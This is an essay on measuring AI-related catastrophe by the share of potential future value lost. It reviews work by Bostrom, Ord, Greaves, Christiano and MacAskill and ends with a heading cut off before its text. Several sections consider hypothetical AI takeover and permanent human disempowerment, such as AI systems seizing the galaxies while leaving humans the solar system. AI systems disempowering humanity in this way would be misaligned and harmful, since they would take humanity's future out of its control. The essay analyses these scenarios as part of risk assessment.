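# Objections to grading AI catastrophe by the share of future value lost

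## What it means to grade an AI outcome by the share of future value lost

Some researchers who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence grade an outcome by the share of the future's potential value that it loses. Extinction loses all of it, the best achievable future loses none, and most other outcomes lie in between. Asking only whether humanity dies out would be simpler, but it would miss other bad outcomes. AI systems could take power and leave some people alive, or humanity could stay in charge but settle for a far worse world than it could have built.

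Nobody knows which future will come, so the researchers use expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of £100 has an expected value of £10, even though it wins either £100 or nothing.

Calculating the share of future value lost requires a number for how good each possible future is. These numbers come from an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. An axiology doesn't settle which acts are right. Someone can think the world would be better if a billionaire's money went to hospitals and still think it wrong to steal the money. The axiology discussed most often in this literature is totalism, on which an outcome's value is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that totalism leads naturally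 to the view that early extinction is enormously bad, because extinction removes all the wellbeing that would have followed. That conclusion is much less clear on a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter because of their effects on particular people, or on a view that puts relieving suffering far ahead of happiness.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic illustration, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, since only the second also prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom (2013) calculates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that at least 10^16 lives of normal length could still come if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion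 years.

### Existential catastrophe and its blurred edge

The standard term for losing that future is existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, which covered more than extinction from the beginning. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of the paper's four categories, the "whimper", includes a civilisation that survives but realises what we value only to a minuscule degree. Bostrom's 2013 paper reclassifies the cases as extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature but dismally flawed civilisation, and a good start that later comes to ruin.

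Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this yes-or-no rule, a future that only just qualifies as OK counts the same as the best future imaginable.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, saying that most of the potential is gone and very little remains. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no suffering on the day but may fix a very bad result for life. Convergence Analysis' *clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

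The edge is also blurred for a second reason. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth, leaving humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems perverse to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was never permanent. They argue that the difficulty arises because potential "isn't binary", and they redefine an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If the chance of escape is 10% and escape would restore everything, the takeover destroys 90% of the expected value. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe, which eliminates the rest.

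This turned a category into a grade. The definition still requires someone to decide what counts as a "large fraction", but the fraction itself is the informative part, and one can report it without making that decision.

A yes-or-no question about catastrophe can hide large differences in how much value is lost, as a 2021 survey showed. Its author asked AI safety researchers how likely it was that the future's overall value would be drastically less than it could have been. In the online discussion afterwards, the author was willing to count a loss of a tenth as an existential catastrophe, while another participant thought most people would take the phrase to mean that a tenth or less was left. A commenter suggested asking for the expected fraction of the future's value that would be lost. The author agreed that a number would have helped, but reasonably replied that anyone who thinks a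 failure with advanced AI almost always destroys 98% or more of the value need not care whether the threshold is 50% or 80%.

The threshold for doom can matter, and so can the differences between outcomes on the same side of it. Two forecasters may both give a 20% probability of doom, but one may mean that everybody dies and the other that AI systems take the galaxies and leave a thriving Earth alone. Neither figure shows how good the outcomes in the other 80% would be.

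### Christiano's estimates, 2019 to 2023

Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people want, used a graded measure as early as 2019. In a conversation with the research group AI Impacts, summarised by Rohin Shah, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and thought a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5%.

Christiano also had reason to start from a low number, because few things can cut the future's value by 10%. Each such cut multiplies what is left by 0.9, so a hundred of them would leave 0.9^100 of the original value, about one part in 38,000. If the future is worth much in expectation, hardly any of the things people worry about can be cuts that large.

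Readers objected that this assumes, without support, that the future is worth much in expectation. One imagined ten Death Stars, each of which would remove 90% of whatever value remained. The expected value never quite reaches zero, and each Death Star is as dangerous as it looks. Another pointed out that risks can be overdetermined. If AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each guarantee a catastrophe, the future's value is saved only if all three are removed.

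The best reply in these discussions compares fragile possible worlds, which face a hundred such threats, with robust ones. A robust world is worth tens of thousands of times as much in expectation as a fragile one, so robust worlds dominate the average unless we are almost certain to be living in a fragile one. Christiano's argument is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a threat, but it is weak against specific evidence that AI is one of the few threats big enough.

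In an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Christiano drew no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses and described often thinking in terms of "the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost". Christiano's estimate of the expected loss from failing to align AI had by then become 10% or 20%, which already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed completely, Christiano expected a loss close to 100%, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth.

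When failure would destroy nearly all future value, the expected loss nearly equals the probability of failure, so the graded measure adds almost nothing. It is more useful for partial losses. Christiano thought there were many of those too, and that misalignment accounted for only a minority of the ways in which humanity would fall short.

In 2023 Christiano distinguished two questions that people often confused, whether most humans die and whether the future is bad. Christiano estimated a 22% probability of an AI takeover and a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of that 20%, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. Christiano's estimate that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years was higher, at 46%. This included the 22 points for takeover,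 the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Christiano warned that the estimates changed from day to day and were precise to only about half a significant figure.

The 46% is still the probability that the future falls into a category. If every future in that category lost all its value, the expected loss would be 46%; if the average one lost half, it would be 23%. One reader pointed out that a tyranny that lasts a thousand years and then ends fits neither the category nor its opposite. A graded measure can account for that case, but the result is unsettling, because a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years.

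Christiano never claimed much precision for these estimates, and AI has changed too much since 2023 for anyone to read them as current forecasts, but the way of counting behind them has lasted.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

"No Easy Eutopia", an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defines the exact version of the measure. It is part of *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series from the research organisation Forethought.

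MacAskill and Moorhouse define two points on the scale. A value of 0 means extinction, in which no humans survive and no morally valuable successor replaces them. A value of 1 means a best feasible future, one as good as humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, which they set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Even better futures are possible, so values can exceed 1. The percentiles are based on the fixed beliefs of an imaginary observer who is far better informed than we are. If those beliefs changed over time, each improvement in humanity's prospects would also raise the standard for a value of 1.

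A lottery gives every other future its number. Take a future F, and compare a guarantee of F with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Adjust p until the guarantee and the gamble are equally good. That p is the value of F. In symbols, with B for the best feasible future and E for extinction:

v(F) = p exactly when F is as good as the gamble (p chance of B, 1 − p chance of E).

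The share of future value forgone is then 1 − v(F). A future worth 0.30 is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, so the share forgone is 70%. A future can also be worse than extinction. If a coin toss between some terrible world and the best feasible future is as good as extinction, the terrible world is worth −1 and the share forgone is 200%.

"As good as" here refers to a moral view's ranking of outcomes, so different views put different numbers on the same future. The method works for any view that meets the four conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The view must compare any two uncertain prospects. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. Whenever B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. And combining each of two prospects with the same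 third one, at the same probabilities, must not change their order. Some serious moral views don't meet these conditions because they hold that some outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good, so no single number can represent the value of each outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly leave such views aside, without calling them unreasonable.

Equal distances on the scale are equally important, so going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, and crossing the halfway mark adds no extra value. MacAskill and Moorhouse still find it useful to name two regions. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

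Under this definition, if a pleasant, peaceful world is worth 0.4, then a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity is better than a guarantee of that world, which many people will find hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves use this example to show that their thesis, that most futures fall far short, is not obvious. They add that someone may think the gamble better, and so hope for it, but still think it very wrong to choose such a risk on behalf of other people.

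### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, turns the scale into a tool for setting priorities. The expected value of the future is the probability of surviving this century times the average value if we survive, plus the probability of not surviving times the average value if we do not. The last term is close to zero by definition. What remains is

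expected value ≈ S × F,

where S, Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given that we avoid it.

In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the average value of a surviving future (F) is 10% of the best feasible one, so the expected value is 8% of a best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

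In general, the ratio between the two gains is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which is very sensitive to the inputs. It is 361 when S is 95% and F is 5%, 9,801 when they are 99% and 1%, and only about 1.9 when they are 65% and 50%. The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems, but not how hard it is to make progress on them. MacAskill regards the doubtful tractability of work on Flourishing as the strongest argument against prioritizing it.

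The model also assumes that S and F are independent, which they may not be. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk still averages 20%. But a person who prevents a catastrophe is probably in the badly run world (the odds are 19 to 1), so the future they save has an expected value of only 1.9%. With these invented numbers, preventing a catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the simple product implies.

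People are now using the model. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who has since joined Forethought, says the essays dramatically changed their mind about the best thing to do. In April 2026, MacAskill brought the text to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, for a week of debate on better futures (MacAskill 2026, *Supplement*).

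### Four futures

To see how the measure works, suppose that AI leads to one of four futures, with invented probabilities and values. The second is permanent human disempowerment, in which a few humans survive but AI systems hold almost all power and resources forever.

| Future | Probability | Value | Share forgone | Contribution to the expected share forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 100% | 10.0 points |
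| AI takeover, a few humans kept | 10% | 0.01 | 99% | 9.9 points |
| Comfortable but limited future | 70% | 0.30 | 70% | 49.0 points |
| Near-best future | 10% | 0.95 | 5% | 0.5 points |

The contributions add up to an expected share forgone of 69.4%, although the chance of extinction is 10%. The chance of losing more than 90% of the value is 20%, and the chance of losing more than half is 90%. All of these figures are correct, and a newspaper could run any of them in a headline as the risk from AI.

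Most of the expected loss, 49 of 69.4 points, comes from the comfortable future, where people might never notice that anything is missing. This affects which changes take priority. If extinction became impossible and its probability were spread proportionally over the other three futures, the expected value would rise from 0.306 to 0.340. Raising the value of the comfortable future from 0.30 to 0.35 would increase the expected value slightly more.

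The average also hides the spread of outcomes, so anyone who cares about the spread needs the whole table. This mixture has the same expected share forgone as a guaranteed future worth 0.306, which has no chance of extinction, and as a gamble with a 69.4% chance of extinction and the best feasible future otherwise.

Dividing the example into Surviving and Flourishing shows a weakness in that model, because the result depends heavily on whether the takeover counts as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell count an outcome as near zero only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The takeover's value, 0.01, is ten times that threshold, so it counts as surviving. S is then 90% and F is 34%, and the problem of poor futures is about 17 times as big as the problem of not surviving. If the takeover counts as not surviving, which is how most people would classify it, S is 80%, F is about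 38%, and the ratio falls to about 6.5, although the expected value hardly changes. MacAskill and Trammell concede that their threshold can classify takeovers in unintuitive ways, and say they could not find a better one.

Critics object that if the loss is measured against the best feasible future, nearly every future counts as a catastrophe, even a free and happy one. They also object that the numbers depend on disputed questions about value, such as whether it keeps rising as more resources are used well or approaches a ceiling. They fear that the measure favours reckless gambles and, at the extreme, leads to fanaticism, which ranks a tiny chance of an enormous good above the certainty of a very large one. They also fear that it could justify overriding people's own choices. Others complain that it obscures the plain fact that extinction kills everyone.

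## A happy and free world that the measure calls a catastrophe

The objection that this measure classifies nearly every future as a catastrophe is easiest to judge by considering a world that almost anyone would welcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one in "No Easy Eutopia" and call it common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, and they live on Earth or beyond it as they prefer. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without putting the world at risk. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

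Many people would say that a future like this is about as good as it needs to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that wealth and freedom for everyone are basically enough, because what matters is that people can live the lives they want. They think this view is probably wrong. They argue that a single flaw could keep common-sense utopia from achieving most of the value within its reach, and that its inhabitants might never notice.

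### Flaws that the inhabitants would not notice

Digital beings, meaning conscious minds that run on computers, are the clearest example. They suffer little in common-sense utopia, but humans might still own them as people own software today, and their lives might be far worse than they could have been. If they greatly outnumber humans, most of the value at stake is in their lives. Owning a being with moral status might also be wrong in itself, even if the being enjoys its work. Giving digital beings full rights may not be safe either, because they could multiply quickly, outvote humans and end up running almost everything. For someone who prizes distinctively human values, that would lose nearly everything worthwhile.

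The inhabitants could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. The main theories of wellbeing give similar advice today, because money, health and education help people whichever theory is right. Their advice diverges once a civilisation can design new kinds of minds. If only pleasant experience matters, varied lives full of friendship and discovery waste resources that could have supported far more bliss, but using those resources for bliss would be wasteful if friendship and discovery matter in themselves.

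Population size raises a similar problem. Under totalism, a small population of very happy people may have only a tiny fraction of the value of a much larger, somewhat less happy one. A critical-level view, which values each life by how far its wellbeing is above or below a set level, can reverse that ranking. It can even give a negative value to a future of happy but very short lives.

Impatience would be enough too. Suppose the inhabitants care 3% less about each successive year. They would then accept one extra unit of value next year at the price of half a unit in every year from a century and a half onwards, because the later losses, once discounted, add up to only about 0.17 units. Over a million years the undiscounted loss is about half a million units. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give this example with a rate of 2%, at which the discounted losses come to about 1.2 units and the trade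 no longer looks attractive. Slightly higher rates rescue the point.)

The list looks more damning than it is, because several of the items are opposites and nobody could believe that all of them are flaws. Still, on any one moral view each question has wrong answers, and a society that isn't trying to find the right ones will often miss them. If there were five questions with two answers each and a society chose at random, it would get all five right one time in 32. But MacAskill and Moorhouse here ask only how good futures would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. They discuss the chance of such an effort in a separate essay.

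The best evidence MacAskill and Moorhouse give that people can live with an enormous flaw and not see it is historical. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims did not think these arrangements wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They add that people with many other moral outlooks see a catastrophe in the present. Devout believers see most of humanity following the wrong faith, opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists see extreme inequality.

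This is good evidence that a society can be badly wrong without knowing it, but it also supports the critics. If socialists, conservatives and environmentalists all live in a moral catastrophe already, and the inhabitants of common-sense utopia may live in another, the word no longer distinguishes one outcome from another. A government deciding which AI outcomes to prevent learns very little from hearing that nearly all of them are catastrophes, especially when the word covers both a world of a hundred billion happy people and a world with no people.

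MacAskill and Moorhouse use "moral catastrophe" for a large loss of value, and they say that a world can involve one and still be better than extinction. Under the standard definitions of existential catastrophe, such a world could count as an existential catastrophe too. If common-sense utopia were permanent and had 3% of the value of the best feasible future, Bostrom's definition, read literally, would imply that humanity's potential had been permanently and drastically curtailed.

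### What happens when the factors are multiplied

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. In the model, the value of a future is the product of N factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. One low factor makes the whole product low. In their example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

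Each factor averages 0.5, so each one added halves the expected value of the future, which is 1/2^N for N factors. With five factors, it is 1/32, or about 0.03. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, as the best feasible future here. A future at the 75th percentile, 0.034, is better than three quarters of the alternatives but has only about 7% of the best feasible value.

A mostly-great future needs half of the best feasible value, which with five factors is 0.24. The probability that the product reaches some level t is

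P(value ≥ t) = 1 − t × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(N−1)/(N−1)!), with L = −ln t.

The formula gives the first three rows of this table. The last row averages the same five factors instead of multiplying them.

| How value is calculated | 99.9th percentile | Half of that | Futures that reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.999 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Product of three factors | 0.83 | 0.41 | 6% |
| Product of five factors | 0.48 | 0.24 | 1.6% |
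| Average of five factors | 0.87 | 0.43 | 69% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse officially define a best feasible future by the stricter 99.99th percentile, and only 0.6% of the five-factor products reach half of that value.

The last two rows describe the same societies. Fewer than 2% of futures pass when the factors are multiplied, but more than two thirds pass when they are added. The model shows how a narrow target could arise, but it can't show that the target is narrow, because the narrowness comes from the decision to multiply.

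MacAskill and Moorhouse defend that decision with two comparisons. The first is that personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied, so people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. The second is that someone with good health, a loving family and a comfortable income who develops severe depression may fall much closer to an average life than to the best ones. This comparison is closer to the subject, but it doesn't fully support the model. Depression can take a great deal from a life without taking 97% of it, whereas in the model any factor can fall almost to zero and bring the whole product down with it. If no factor could fall below 0.9, the product of five could never fall below 0.59, and every future would be mostly great. The critic's disagreement with the model is therefore about how much one flaw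 can destroy when everything else goes well.

The result also depends on assuming that the five factors are independent, but a society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably think carefully about population and wellbeing too. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, about 13% of futures reach half of the best feasible value, which is eight times as many as with independent factors but still a small minority.

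A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made a different criticism, calling it a major mistake to let the factors run only from 0 to 1, which means no future in the model can be worse than extinction. The reader thought it easy to imagine worse futures, such as ones where people spread suffering wildlife through space or give digital beings no moral consideration. In that case, efforts to increase humanity's power could do harm.

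If just one of the five factors can run from −1 to 1, half of all futures become worse than extinction, and the expected value drops from 0.03 to exactly zero. If two factors can be negative, multiplying them no longer makes sense, because two disastrous factors would give a positive result. The problem is the multiplication, since the scale itself allows negative values. MacAskill says the series concentrates on making good futures better, and Moorhouse later told readers that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused and did not think them negligible. That is a fair choice of subject, but it means 0.03 is not an estimate of what the future is worth.

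### Measuring from the future we expect

In the four-future example, about 71% of the expected loss comes from the comfortable but limited future and only 14% from extinction. Someone who finds this perverse may be objecting to the baseline, which is the best feasible future. That future has only a one in ten thousand chance of being matched or beaten, and people don't usually count failing to win a lottery as a loss.

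Greaves, like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, defines existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, but adds that the loss must be permanent. This definition sets a lower baseline, because it takes the total to be the difference in value between the future we currently expect and immediate, painless extinction. Greaves gives no exact threshold, and thinks 90% and 50% would both be reasonable, because the concept is vague.

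If extinction has a value of 0 and the currently expected value is M, an event that settles on future F loses the fraction

(M − v(F)) / M.

In the four-future example M is 0.306, which gives these results:

| Event that settles on | Value | Loss from the best feasible future | Loss from the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| AI takeover, a few humans kept | 0.01 | 99% | 97% |
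| Comfortable but limited future | 0.30 | 70% | 2% |
| Near-best future | 0.95 | 5% | a gain of 210% |

The categories now match ordinary speech. Extinction and takeover are catastrophes at either of Greaves's thresholds, the comfortable future is roughly what we expected, and the near-best future is a windfall. Greaves discusses a term for such windfalls, "existential eucatastrophe". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested it for an event that raises expected value by at least about as much as the future was already worth.

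Greaves also notes that some losses are hard to describe as events. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not. Founding one could therefore count as a eucatastrophe without the failure to do so counting as a catastrophe. The loss in a common-sense utopia with an unnoticed flaw is often of this kind, because nothing goes wrong on any particular day and people never do the better thing.

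The repair has a drawback, because the worse our prospects become, the less there is to lose. Suppose there is a 97% chance of the AI takeover and a 3% chance of the comfortable future. The expected value is then about 0.019. The takeover still has a value of 0.01, but it now loses only 47% of what we expected, so with a threshold of 50% it is no longer an existential catastrophe. The comfortable future, which fell 2% short of expectations before, would be worth sixteen times what we expected. If we instead had a 90% chance of the near-best future and a 10% chance of the comfortable one, settling for the comfortable future would lose 66% of the expected value, and the same happy world would again count as a catastrophe.

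The measure can also miss a slow decline if someone updates the baseline after each event. Five successive events that each destroy 40% of the remaining value would together destroy 92% of the original value, but none would reach the 50% threshold for a catastrophe.

Greaves considers a similar difficulty, the "problem of old catastrophes". Suppose a permanent dictatorship took power in 2010 and everyone has known this ever since. By 2023 people's expectations already include it, so the takeover causes no loss when measured from 2023. One answer is that it was a catastrophe relative to 2010, and that we should always specify a date when we call something a catastrophe. This seems right, and it would also handle the slow decline, provided that people remember to measure from when the decline began. But two people who start from different dates, or from different evidence, can then disagree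 about whether something is a catastrophe even if they agree about everything that will happen.

The best feasible baseline avoids this problem because it doesn't change when our expectations fall. The expected future is the better baseline for deciding what to call an event, since it distinguishes a common-sense utopia from an empty planet. But it is nearly useless for asking how much better things could be, because by that measure a civilisation that expected mediocrity and got it would have lost nothing. A third option is to measure from the world today, which matters more when humans keep a small part of a very large universe.

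Changing the baseline also doesn't affect how actions rank, only the share of value we call lost. Raising the value of the comfortable future from 0.30 to 0.35 adds 0.05 on either baseline.

### Whether a low score makes a world barren

Defenders of the measure can also drop the word "catastrophe" and keep the grades, since comparing 0.30 with 0.01 doesn't require a threshold. This reply works well if common-sense utopia has a value of 0.30, because a reader can see at once that such a world is far better than extinction and far from the best possible future.

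The reply is weaker if the future has only a tiny share of the best feasible value. Moorhouse conceded that the framing could have a "missing mood" while answering readers' questions during the forum's week on better futures, which Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. Common-sense utopia might have only one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value, which makes it sound barren and hollow, but its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real and could dwarf everything good in human history so far.

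That is a reasonable correction to the tone. Someone with £50,000 in savings has one twenty-thousandth of a billionaire's fortune but isn't destitute. Readers can learn little about an absolute amount from being told what fraction it is of a very large one, so a report that gave only the fraction would mislead them about what it would be like to live in that world.

But a change of tone doesn't remove the comparison behind the low number. On this scale, a value of 0.00001 means that common-sense utopia improves on extinction by only a hundred-thousandth as much as the best feasible future does. A value that low also falls below MacAskill and Trammell's threshold for Surviving, so a hundred billion happy people would count as a failure to survive. Anyone who finds that absurd has much more reason to doubt the theory of value that produced the number than to doubt the scale, since a different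 theory could give the same world 0.9.

### Whether futures fall into two clusters

According to Bostrom, the yes-or-no category of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. If there are two such clusters, any threshold between them will sort futures correctly, so it hardly matters whether the threshold is 10% or 50%. The objection about common-sense utopia would then weaken, because few futures would be good enough to admire and still lose most of their value.

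MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against this picture in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They call a precise version of it Dichotomy. On this view, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with value near zero and one with very high value, and no action can move the future to anywhere in between. If this were true, the only way to help would be to make the good cluster more likely, which would justify Bostrom's maxipok rule of maximising the chance of an OK outcome.

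They divide the effect of an action into two parts to show what would be lost if Dichotomy is false. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value if we do. The subscript b marks the case where we waste our time or money, and x the case where we take the action. If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the gain is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from a lower chance of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from a better future without one. In the four-future example, P is 80% and K is about 0.38 if both extinction and takeover count as catastrophes. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15% gains about 0.019. Raising the comfortable future from 0.30 to 0.35 gains 0.035, all in the second term, so someone who counted only catastrophes would record no gain.

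MacAskill and Assadi examine several arguments for Dichotomy, which differ sharply on where common-sense utopia belongs. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best possible path. On that argument, common-sense utopia is only a stage, and its people will eventually notice the flaw and correct it. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world and who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

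A more careful version of Bostrom's suggestion relies on wealth. People eventually have all the private comforts they want, but they can keep doing more good for others by spending more. Once everyone is immensely rich, even people with only a weak wish to do good should therefore end up spending most of their resources on it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires never run out, such as a wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. The desire to be the richest person alive also has no limit if many people share it. And people who do spend on morality may have the wrong morality and build endless temples to their god.

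If value instead has a low ceiling, common-sense utopia may already be close to it and so belong in the good cluster. The ceiling has to sit in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving futures to come near it but high enough for the future to hold much more value than the present. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that badness has no matching floor, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures would then spread out below zero instead of forming a second cluster.

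The remaining argument puts common-sense utopia in the bad cluster because the best use of resources may produce at least a thousand times as much value as nearly every other likely use. A civilisation that missed it would then achieve almost none of the value it could have. There is some evidence that experiences differ enormously in value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one preliminary survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may behave similarly. A ratio of two is also far below a thousand. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, and the evidence doesn't seem to justify a stronger conclusion.

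So common-sense utopia could be a passing stage, a near-best future or almost worthless, depending on why someone believes that futures fall into two clusters. People who believe this for different reasons disagree about the case that the category was supposed to settle.

MacAskill and Assadi's strongest argument against Dichotomy, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If half the resources go to people who use them optimally and half to people who waste them, the future gets about half of the best feasible value, and a slightly different division would give a slightly different result. One commenter objected that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, so nearly all surviving futures would be worth about the same. That could recreate two clusters, one at extinction and one around the average. But anything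 that made each group a little more likely to use its share well would raise the value of the whole second cluster, which Dichotomy says no action can do.

MacAskill and Assadi add that uncertainty works against Dichotomy. Someone who gives some weight to a two-cluster picture and some to a continuous one will assign substantial probability to middling outcomes, unless far more is at stake in the two-cluster case. They reply that if we gave theories extra weight for having enormous stakes, the theory with the largest stakes would determine the decision.

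On the forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that they had argued against too strong a claim. Cotton-Barratt wrote that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be true or false, and the question is how often it gives better advice than other rules (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). Cotton-Barratt doubted that Bostrom would have accepted Dichotomy in its strict form and proposed a weaker claim. It says that most things that could become locked in, with predictable long-term effects that take us away from the best outcomes, would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been otherwise, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. Cotton-Barratt allowed for exceptions, including an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

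This is a better defence of the category than Dichotomy, because it needs only a tendency. It also compares an event with what would have happened without it, which is the more sensible baseline. But it requires flaws to be very destructive, more so than in MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model. Suppose an event fixes one of the model's five factors forever and leaves the others open. The factor would have averaged 0.5, so the event leaves less than 10% of the expected value only if it fixes the factor below 0.05. Only one in ten of the harmful lock-ins (those below 0.5) is that bad. Even if an event fixes all five factors at once, only about 43% of the harmful results leave less than 10% of the expected value. The model's numbers are invented, so this can't refute Cotton-Barratt. But someone can consistently think that nearly all futures fall far short of the best and that most lock-ins would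 be partial losses, which a count of catastrophes would miss.

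## Humans keep the solar system and AI takes the rest

Suppose that AI systems take nearly everything but leave the solar system to humans for good. The people there are healthy, free and happy, and nobody interferes with them. The AI systems spread through the rest of the reachable universe, which has about 10^22 stars by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count, but they feel nothing and create nothing of value. Humans live well around one star, and all the others go to waste. (Whether AI systems could have good lives of their own is a separate question.)

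This outcome is a gentle form of permanent disempowerment, and readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, disagreed about it in 2025. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there often, counts it as an existential catastrophe. Several critics thought it absurd to put a happy solar system in the same category as everyone's death. The case is also a good test of the charge that measuring the share of future value lost assumes totalism without saying so, because under totalism this settlement scores almost zero.

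### Why Nesov calls it a catastrophe

Nesov thinks this future is likely as well as bad. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov argues that the species now at risk of extinction are those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that farm animals suffer because they are useful to people. Very advanced AI systems would have no use for humans and could keep them comfortable with almost no resources, so even slight concern for humanity might save it. Most people wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. But slight concern wouldn't make the AI systems give up the galaxies, which are nearly everything they could have.

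Readers doubted that this balance would hold. One thought AI systems that valued humans a little less would let them die, while systems that valued them a little more would share power. Another recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that Earth's sunlight would matter as little to such an AI as a few dollars do to a billionaire, but billionaires don't give you a few dollars. Nesov answered that philanthropy exists, and that humanity as a whole is harder to overlook than one stranger.

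Nesov describes a loss to the people living in the solar system as well as to those who never get to exist. A fixed amount of matter supports a fixed amount of computation, so nobody in the solar system could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the AI systems in charge. A small allotment would also limit how long people and civilisations could last after the stars have burnt out. Nesov counts about 4 billion reachable galaxies (MacAskill and Moorhouse say 20 billion) and regards them as humanity's to lose, because we know of no rival for them. If AI systems leave humanity with only the solar system within ten years, people could have had far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, before building AI that powerful.

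If humans keep only one star out of billions of galaxies, that fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe as a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Nesov therefore warns that a forecaster who puts the probability of doom at 20% can, without contradiction, put existential catastrophe at 90% to 98% if most of the futures without doom look like this one. But Nesov doesn't equate this outcome with extinction. In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Nesov separates extinction, disempowerment and eutopia, and grants that not everyone will see disempowerment as a disaster, since many people already feel powerless but fine.

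### Measuring from the world today

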